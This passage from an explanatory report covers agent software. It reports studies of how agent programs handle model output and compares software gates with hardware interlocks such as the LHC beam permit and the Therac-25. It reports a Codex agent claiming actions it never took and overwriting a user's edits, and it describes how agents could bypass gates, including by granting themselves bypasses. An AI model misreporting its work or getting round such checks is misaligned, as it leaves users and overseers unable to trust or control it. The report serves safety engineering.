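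The fixes ranged from 1 to 366 lines. They stopped the original case in all 38 mechanisms and a variation of it in 35. Fifteen mechanisms remained partly open, mostly because closing them would have required judgment about meaning, stronger isolation or new infrastructure. Weng and colleagues wrote the fixes for attacks they already knew, so the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who adapts. The existing tests for the changed files could run for 19 of the mechanisms, and all still passed.

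For three mechanisms, the fix only labeled text as untrusted in the prompt. The label removed the harmful effect in one mechanism and made no difference in another. The third showed no harmful effect even without the label. This fits the earlier finding that labeling a message as unverified did not make models less likely to follow it.

### Tests of the code that handles replies

Developers could find some of these gaps by testing how their programs respond to bad replies. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the tests of ten open-source agents, six of which are also in the call-site study. They identified the code that depends on a model's output and measured how much of it the existing tests ran. On average, the tests ran 44% of its lines and 41% of its branches (alternative routes through the code), close to the figures for the programs as a whole.

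A test can run a line of code without detecting a fault in it, so Xiong and colleagues inserted small faults into the code that handles model output and counted how many made a test fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of the faults, ranging from 4% for RD-Agent to 71% for Kimi Code. Developers of all ten agents replace the model with prepared replies in their tests, but Kimi Code's developers have built reusable tools that produce many kinds of valid replies and event sequences.

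In a sample of 700 conditions that depend on model output, 47% checked only whether something was present or had the right shape, and 4% applied a policy. Tests covered every outcome of just 26% of the conditions, and of 18% of those that handle error recovery. The low coverage of error recovery may help explain how fail-open handling goes unnoticed.

Xiong and colleagues also built a test generator that takes account of the contracts between an agent's parts, such as the expected data and the order of calls. It found 122 bugs in the ten agents, 88 of them new. Of 250 past bugs in the agents, it detected 43, while the best general-purpose generator detected 2.

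*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 157 open-source agent projects. It found ordinary software tests in 87% of them, but tests with prompt injections or other adversarial input in only 5%. Safeguards were more common than adversarial tests. Of the 148 projects in which a model can cause commands to run, 137 had some form of approval or authorization, and 103 could isolate the commands from the rest of the computer.

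These figures show that a safeguard exists somewhere in a project, not that it works or covers every route. Dai and colleagues identified 123 projects in which an action that needs a check in one mode might be available through another, such as an automatic mode. They treated these as cases to investigate, not confirmed faults.

A test with a live model has another difficulty, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes. The same test can pass on one run and fail on the next even though nothing in the program has changed. If an invoice model misreads a certain layout 5% of the time, one test will usually miss the problem, and 20 runs will reveal it with a probability of

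1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

It takes 59 runs to reach 95%. Developers can also check that certain relationships hold across runs instead of expecting one exact reply. For example, changing the order of the items on an invoice should not change its total.

### Errors that users discover

Faults that tests miss can reach users. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 255 bug reports from Codex, Gemini CLI and the agent frameworks LangChain and CrewAI. Each bug appeared only when the model replied in a certain way and the surrounding program handled the reply badly.

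The largest group, 108 reports, were silent errors, in which the agent seemed to work normally but the result was wrong. In one, Codex said it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. The user had never given it access to those tools, and the log contained no such actions. The true share of silent errors is probably higher than the 42% in these reports, because users can't report errors they don't notice.

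Checks on the form of a reply did little to catch models that ignored their instructions. In 54 of 67 such cases the error was silent, because the reply was still well formed. Unexpected arguments to tools more often led to a crash, an error message or a series of failed retries.

Users and developers often disagreed about the remedy. In 66% of the reports, users blamed the surrounding program or proposed changing it. Developers adopted such a change in 24% and blamed the model in 15%. In most of the others, they took no clear position or did not respond. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's edits, and the user suggested that the program record file versions before applying the model's changes. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this approach and that the solution had to come from the model.

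The better remedy depends on the fault. Code can reject an invalid tool argument no matter which model produced it, and fixes for such arguments were the most common program changes in the reports. An instruction such as "do only what the user asked" is much harder to enforce in code.

### Human review in deployed systems

Organizations that use agents rely heavily on people to find errors. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Among the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% used human review, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rule-based checks, with many combining these methods. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review outputs, typically those where the judge had low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

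Most of these agents also work within narrow limits. According to Pan and colleagues, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Some can only read data, and others can make changes only after those changes pass checks in a separate test environment. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected answers and relied instead on methods such as user feedback and comparisons between versions.

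A difference in what was counted may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that a person never sees 73% of the outputs that reach control flow or execution. Weng and colleagues counted individual outputs, and an agent can make many internal decisions before it presents a result for review. The samples also differ, because Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, while the call-site study used popular open-source programs. The survey dates from 2025, so teams may allow their agents more freedom now.

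Reviewing the final result works for a report that someone reads before acting on it, but it comes too late for the invoice system, which has already made the payment.

### Research on validating agents

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classifies 262 papers on validating agents and other autonomous systems, and describes five assumptions of simple component testing that agents break. The invoice examples below are illustrations.

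| Assumption | How the invoice system could break it |
|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result | The model reads a blurred total differently on each run |
| Evidence about the parts supports claims about the whole | Each component passes its tests, but they treat credit notes differently |
| Developers can state requirements exactly | "Ask a person when unsure" has no exact test |
| Test conditions stay close to real ones | Suppliers change the layout of their invoices |
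| A system that was correct at release stays correct | The provider updates the model |

Research has concentrated on how well agents perform tasks, the main subject of 105 papers. Another 61 dealt mainly with safety, 47 with multi-agent systems, 35 with regulation, and 14 with whether a system remains valid over time. A company deciding when to retest its invoice model will therefore find little work on that question.

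Of the 47 papers on multi-agent systems, 36 contributed benchmarks, but none contributed an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence. Of the 35 papers on regulation, 20 contributed one. Developers could use an assurance case to explain why a reader, a gate and a payment program are safe together, including what each one assumes about the others.

Mirto and colleagues counted papers without judging their quality, so the counts show where researchers have worked but not how well their methods perform. One person selected the papers. The selection ends in March 2026, so it leaves out the call-site study and the 2026 studies of tests and bug reports.

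## Safety interlocks in machines and how far the comparison holds

Engineers protected dangerous machines from bad commands and failed parts long before agent programs existed. One of their main tools is the interlock, a device that prevents an action unless specified conditions are met. This section explains how interlocks work in a nuclear airlock and a particle accelerator, and uses a radiotherapy machine to show what can happen when a manufacturer replaces them with software.

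### The airlock of a nuclear reactor

A nuclear reactor sits inside a containment, a sealed structure that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. Workers enter through an airlock with a door at each end, and a mechanical interlock allows only one door to open at a time.

*Changes Related to LCO 3.6.2, Containment Air Locks* (NRC, 2014), a US nuclear regulator's document on the AP1000 reactor design, explains why one closed air lock door is enough. Each door can withstand more than the highest pressure that engineers expect after an accident, and rising pressure inside pushes the doors more tightly against their seals.

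The interlock ensures that the airlock's two doors are never open at once, but it doesn't inspect whoever is inside. Quarantine similarly keeps an invoice record out of the payment program's reach, while the gate inspects the record.

The rules also specify what the plant's staff must do when a part fails.

| Fault | Within 1 hour | Within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One door does not work | Confirm that the other door is closed | Lock that door, then check the lock every 31 days |
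| The interlock does not work | Confirm that a working door is closed | Lock that door, then check the lock every 31 days |
| The airlock fails in another way, for example because both doors leak | Confirm that a door is closed | Repair the airlock |

If the staff miss a deadline, they have 36 hours to bring the reactor to a lower temperature and pressure, where the airlock rules no longer apply. People may still use an airlock with a broken interlock if someone stands there to make sure only one door opens at a time.

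### The Large Hadron Collider's beam permit

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends two beams of protons around an underground ring 27 kilometers long. Each beam can store up to 364 megajoules, enough to wreck parts of the machine. Schmidt explains in *Machine Protection and Interlock Systems for Circular Machines* that more than 3,600 monitors around the ring detect stray particles. If any monitor detects too many, the interlock system triggers magnets that steer both beams out of the ring and into blocks built to absorb them. For the fastest magnet failure the system can handle this way, all of this must happen in less than a millisecond.

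The beams may circulate only while every required condition holds. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, writes this as a logical formula:

permission = condition 1 AND condition 2 AND … AND condition n

Permission is an active signal that travels around the ring through a series of controllers, any of which can interrupt it. If the signal doesn't arrive, the beams leave the ring. A cut cable therefore has the same effect as a detected fault.

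The LHC also separates protection from control. ATLAS, one of its large detectors, has a safety system that can shut down equipment without relying on the software that normally runs the detector. The interlocks that protect people are separate from those that protect the machine, although the system that controls access to the tunnel can request removal of the beams.

Sakharov distinguishes an interlock from an alarm, which only informs people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Open Door Policies at Nuclear Plants Go Awry* describes a pair of reactor-building doors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The doors had red and green warning lights but no interlock, and people opened both at once. A label marking a message as unverified works like those lights, because a model can still use the message.

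### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the causes in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. AECL left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

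Two patients died after separate accidents in Tyler, Texas, in which the operator entered "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The software stored this choice in a shared two-byte record. One task read the first byte to position the turntable, which places equipment in the beam's path, and another read the second byte to set up the beam. Setting the magnets took about eight seconds, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam kept its X-ray settings, and the software apparently did not check that the two matched.

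The Therac-20 had the same software fault, but it injured nobody because its protective circuits prevented the beam from turning on. Leveson and Turner report that a physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that fuses blew whenever new students used the machine, and traced this to the fault.

After another software fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration demanded a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also announced a circuit that would stop the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety should never depend on software alone, and that manufacturers should keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

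### Putting the gate outside the model's control

A safeguard should not depend on the thing it controls, and a gate between AI components can largely meet this rule. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on their experience with language-model agents at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility near Chicago. They advise developers to enforce physical limits in the instrument's built-in software, its control library or the tools the agent calls, and never to rely on the agent to respect them. The system should also restrict which commands the agent can send and how quickly, and an operator must be able to override the agent at once.

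In the invoice system, the gate could run as a separate program with its own bank password, so no model could pay anyone directly. The gate's decision should also override anything a model writes. One reactor control system described in an NRC document similarly ignores lower-priority commands that conflict with an active interlock.

A software gate is still less independent than the circuits in the Therac-20. The gate and the agent may run on the same computer, where an agent with permission to run commands could change the gate's settings. Even a gate on another computer may not cover every route. Khan excludes shared files from SoundGate's protection, so a tool could bypass the gate by writing a payment order to a folder that another program reads. A payment limit that the bank enforces, and that only a named person can raise, would be closer to a hardware interlock.

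Hardware does not guarantee independence either. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective on the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### Permission that lapses

In the LHC's design, the magnets that remove the beam must fire if someone disconnects the cable that triggers them. Schmidt calls this fail-safe design, and it carries over well to software. For each invoice record, the gate could issue a release that expires after ten minutes, and the payment program could require an unexpired release before paying. If the gate crashed or lost its connection, payments would stop without anyone having to notice the fault. Gemini CLI's policy check has the opposite default and allows a tool call when the checking model returns nothing.

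Expiring releases do not help if the gate keeps running but no longer checks properly. For example, an update could break the comparison of amounts so that it always returns "match". Sakharov calls this a latent failure, in which the gate still gives permission but the protection is gone. The fault can stay hidden until a wrong record arrives, unless a test finds it first.

### Safe states and unsafe changes

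A machine can be safe in each of two states and unsafe while it changes between them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could safely deliver either electrons or X-rays, but the accidents in Tyler, Texas, happened because it had changed only half of its settings. Sakharov argues that protection has to cover changes between states too. At the LHC, for example, the magnets that inject new particles switch off once acceleration starts, because they could deflect a beam that is already circulating.

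The payment program can also read an invoice record that is only partly updated. Suppose the model first reads Harlow Paper's invoice as 1,600.00 dollars and then corrects it to 1,480.00 euros. If the payment program reads the record after the currency has changed but before the amount has, it pays 1,600.00 euros. A quarantine step that stores each version as a whole and releases only complete versions prevents this.

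Du and colleagues recommend two similar protections for instruments. Guards should mark an instrument as busy and reject new commands until it finishes, because parallel commands can have unpredictable effects. Agents should also call tools that perform a whole procedure, such as taking images at given positions, instead of moving motors and opening shutters with separate calls. Developers can then set the order of the steps in code and test it. These tools work for routine procedures, but developers cannot list every possible sequence for an agent with an open-ended task.

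### Bypasses with conditions

Operators sometimes need to switch off an interlock. The NRC text lets staff disable the one on the airlock when the reactor's condition does not require a sealed containment, so that both doors can stay open while many people go in and out.

CERN, which runs the LHC, divides the inputs to the collider's interlock system into those that operators can temporarily mask and those that they can never mask. Software cannot change which inputs are maskable. A mask works only while the beam is too weak to cause damage, so a forgotten mask stops working once the beam becomes dangerous.

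An invoice gate can follow the same rule. If the purchasing system is down, staff might skip the comparison with purchase orders, but only for payments under 50 euros. The gate would also have to cap the daily total of these payments, because a fraudster could otherwise split a 1,960-euro bill into 40 payments of 49 euros.

The agent must not be able to grant itself a bypass, as it could in an early version of SoundGate. Memory creates a similar risk, since an agent may recall that an operator approved the same action last week. Du and colleagues state that a remembered approval must never replace the authorization record.

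### Tests and shared causes

The NRC text requires a test of the airlock interlock every 24 months. The NRC considers this interval sufficient because the mechanism is purely mechanical, normal use does not strain it, and it has usually passed when tested at that interval. Any update can break a software gate, so it needs a test after each change and at short intervals in between.

Suppose a company processes 500 invoices a day and its gate fails silently at a random time. On average, the fault goes unnoticed for half the interval between tests, which lets through 1,750 unchecked invoices with a weekly test and 250 with a daily one.

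The test has to cover the whole path from the sensor to the final action, because Sakharov warns that a successful test of a sensor or of the interlock's logic does not show that the final action works. For invoices, a tester could send a record with a known error through the real gate to a dummy payment program and check that no payment comes out. Schmidt also recommends running protection systems before anyone depends on them. A company could run a new gate for several weeks while people still approve every payment, and compare its decisions with theirs.

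Testing each gate separately does not reveal a cause that disables several at once. Sakharov gives a simplified formula for two safeguards:

P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂

Here c is the probability that a shared cause disables both safeguards, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that each fails for its own reasons. If q₁ and q₂ are both 1% and c is 0.1%, both safeguards fail in about 0.11% of cases, 11 times as often as they would without the shared cause. Reducing q₁ to 0.1% would lower the rate of joint failure only to about 0.10%.

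The LHC reduces shared causes of failure in its protection systems by measuring different physical quantities. If a critical magnet loses power, one system can detect the change in its current and another can detect the particles that stray as a result. Both systems still depend on the same equipment to remove the beam, so they are not fully independent.

AI gates are at a disadvantage here because different models often make the same mistakes. Checking an invoice against the purchase order is closer to the LHC's approach than having a second model read the same invoice.

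### How much evidence a safeguard needs

IEC 61508 is a widely used industrial standard for safety systems built from electrical and programmable electronic parts. Schmidt describes its safety integrity levels, which rank a hazard by how often it could occur and how bad the consequences would be. A higher level requires more effort to show that the protection is strong enough.

The LHC's designers adopted this ranking but did not follow the standard strictly. They gave level 1 to the risk that a thin measuring wire moves through the beam at the wrong time, because the damage would be minor. They gave level 3 or 4 to a power failure that deflects the full beam, because it is likely to happen and could be catastrophic without protection.

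A company could rank its invoice errors in the same way. A due date that is off by one day needs little protection, while a change to a supplier's bank account needs much more. It is harder to show that a gate meets a high level. If the gate relies on a model, the evidence has to come mostly from tests, and the number of tests rises quickly. To be 95% confident that a gate misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong records, a company needs about 3,000 wrong test records in a row without a miss:

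0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

For 1 in 100,000, it needs about 300,000. Simple code is easier to justify because developers can also examine its logic.

A calculated failure rate can be badly wrong if it leaves out the most likely cause. AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but the analysis apparently excluded software errors. In September 1985, AECL claimed that a repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but that December a Therac-25 with the repair gave a patient in Yakima an overdose.

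### No sensor for truth

An interlock measures a physical quantity, such as the position of a door or the current in a magnet, but no instrument can measure whether a sentence is true. A gate that finds 1,480.00 in an invoice still cannot determine whether the company owes that amount.

One reply is that interlocks rarely measure the harm itself either. The airlock's interlock responds to the position of the doors, not to escaping radioactive material. This works because engineers have designed and tested the doors so that one closed door keeps leakage within limits. A company can likewise have code check a stand-in for what it cares about, such as whether an invoice matches both an order and a delivery record. This stand-in is less reliable than door position, because someone can enter the wrong price in an order or confirm a delivery that never arrived.

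Physical sensors also give plausible but wrong readings. In the first Tyler accident, the intense beam overwhelmed the Therac-25's radiation sensors. The display showed 6 units of radiation when the operator had requested 202, so she resumed the treatment. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a magnet on one airlock door at a nuclear plant was so strong that the interlock circuit registered the other door as closed when it was open.

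Schmidt describes a case from the LHC in March 2011 that resembles a wrong invoice amount. A faulty monitor showed the beam far from its proper position, and the steering system kept correcting the beam until the machine lost it. Schmidt's remedy is to check a different quantity, the strength of the correcting magnets, which becomes abnormal when the system responds to a false reading. Similarly, an invoice amount can be checked against the purchase order.

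Two differences remain after these replies. Sensor faults are usually accidents, whereas a fraudster can keep rewriting an invoice until it passes. Also, some outputs, such as the conclusion of a market report, have no second quantity to compare them with. A gate can limit what the consumer does with such an output but cannot confirm that it is right. Du and colleagues recommend letting an operator approve each action that the system cannot undo, although this depends on the operator's judgment.

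### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems have no harmless way to stop, as Ariane 5 showed. Even a locked door can be dangerous if it keeps staff from equipment they must repair or adjust by hand during a reactor accident. An NRC review examined whether failed electronic locks could cause this, and found that most plants had no such problem because their locks opened on failure, staff had mechanical keys, or few areas had these locks. Doors in the same plant, such as an airlock door and an office door, can therefore need opposite defaults for when a lock fails.

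Where stopping is dangerous, designers can use what Sakharov calls fault tolerance, keeping a function working after a part fails, for example by adding a backup. For some agent tasks, they can also choose where a stop may occur. If an agent is moving customer accounts between two databases, a stop halfway could leave some accounts in neither. The gate should check the whole job before it starts, then either let it finish or restore the original state.

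Some failures leave no time for any check to react. The LHC's injection magnets can misfire too quickly for the interlock system to respond, so absorbers stand where the stray beam would hit. An instant bank transfer may also be impossible to recall. Even if every check fails, a company can limit the loss by keeping only a few days' worth of payments in the account that the program uses.

Unnecessary stops also cause problems. Schmidt reported that the LHC's protection against beam accidents had allowed no damage or near misses, but that the machine's availability was still too low for future operation. Sakharov adds that frequent false alarms can hide real faults.

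### Failure rates that change

The two-year interval for the airlock test relies on past experience with the same kind of mechanism. A model's error rate can change much faster, for example when a large supplier redesigns its invoices or the provider updates the model.

Machines can also fail in ways that past experience did not predict. In 2008, an electrical fault at the LHC released much more helium into the tunnel than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis, and engineers had to revise both the analysis and the protection. The Therac-25 reused software routines that had caused no known injuries in earlier machines. Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, so software that was safe in one machine may be dangerous in another. With AI, such a change can be invisible to the customer, because a provider can update a hosted model without the customer doing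 anything, whereas somebody has to install a new airlock door.

A company can use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and test again before switching versions. It can also put the most important checks in code, as ContrAgent does, so the rules stay the same when the model changes.

Regular sampling can detect changes that these measures miss. Suppose the company checks 100 randomly chosen paid invoices against their records each week, and normally finds errors in 1% of them. It could withdraw permission for automatic payments whenever a sample contains four or more errors. At the normal error rate, this would happen by chance in about 2% of weeks. If the error rate rose to 5%, each weekly sample would have a 74% chance of triggering the withdrawal.

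This resembles the LHC's permit, but it reacts over days instead of milliseconds, and some wrong payments would go out before it reacted. The share of records the gate rejects could give an earlier warning, but it would not reveal errors that pass the gate.
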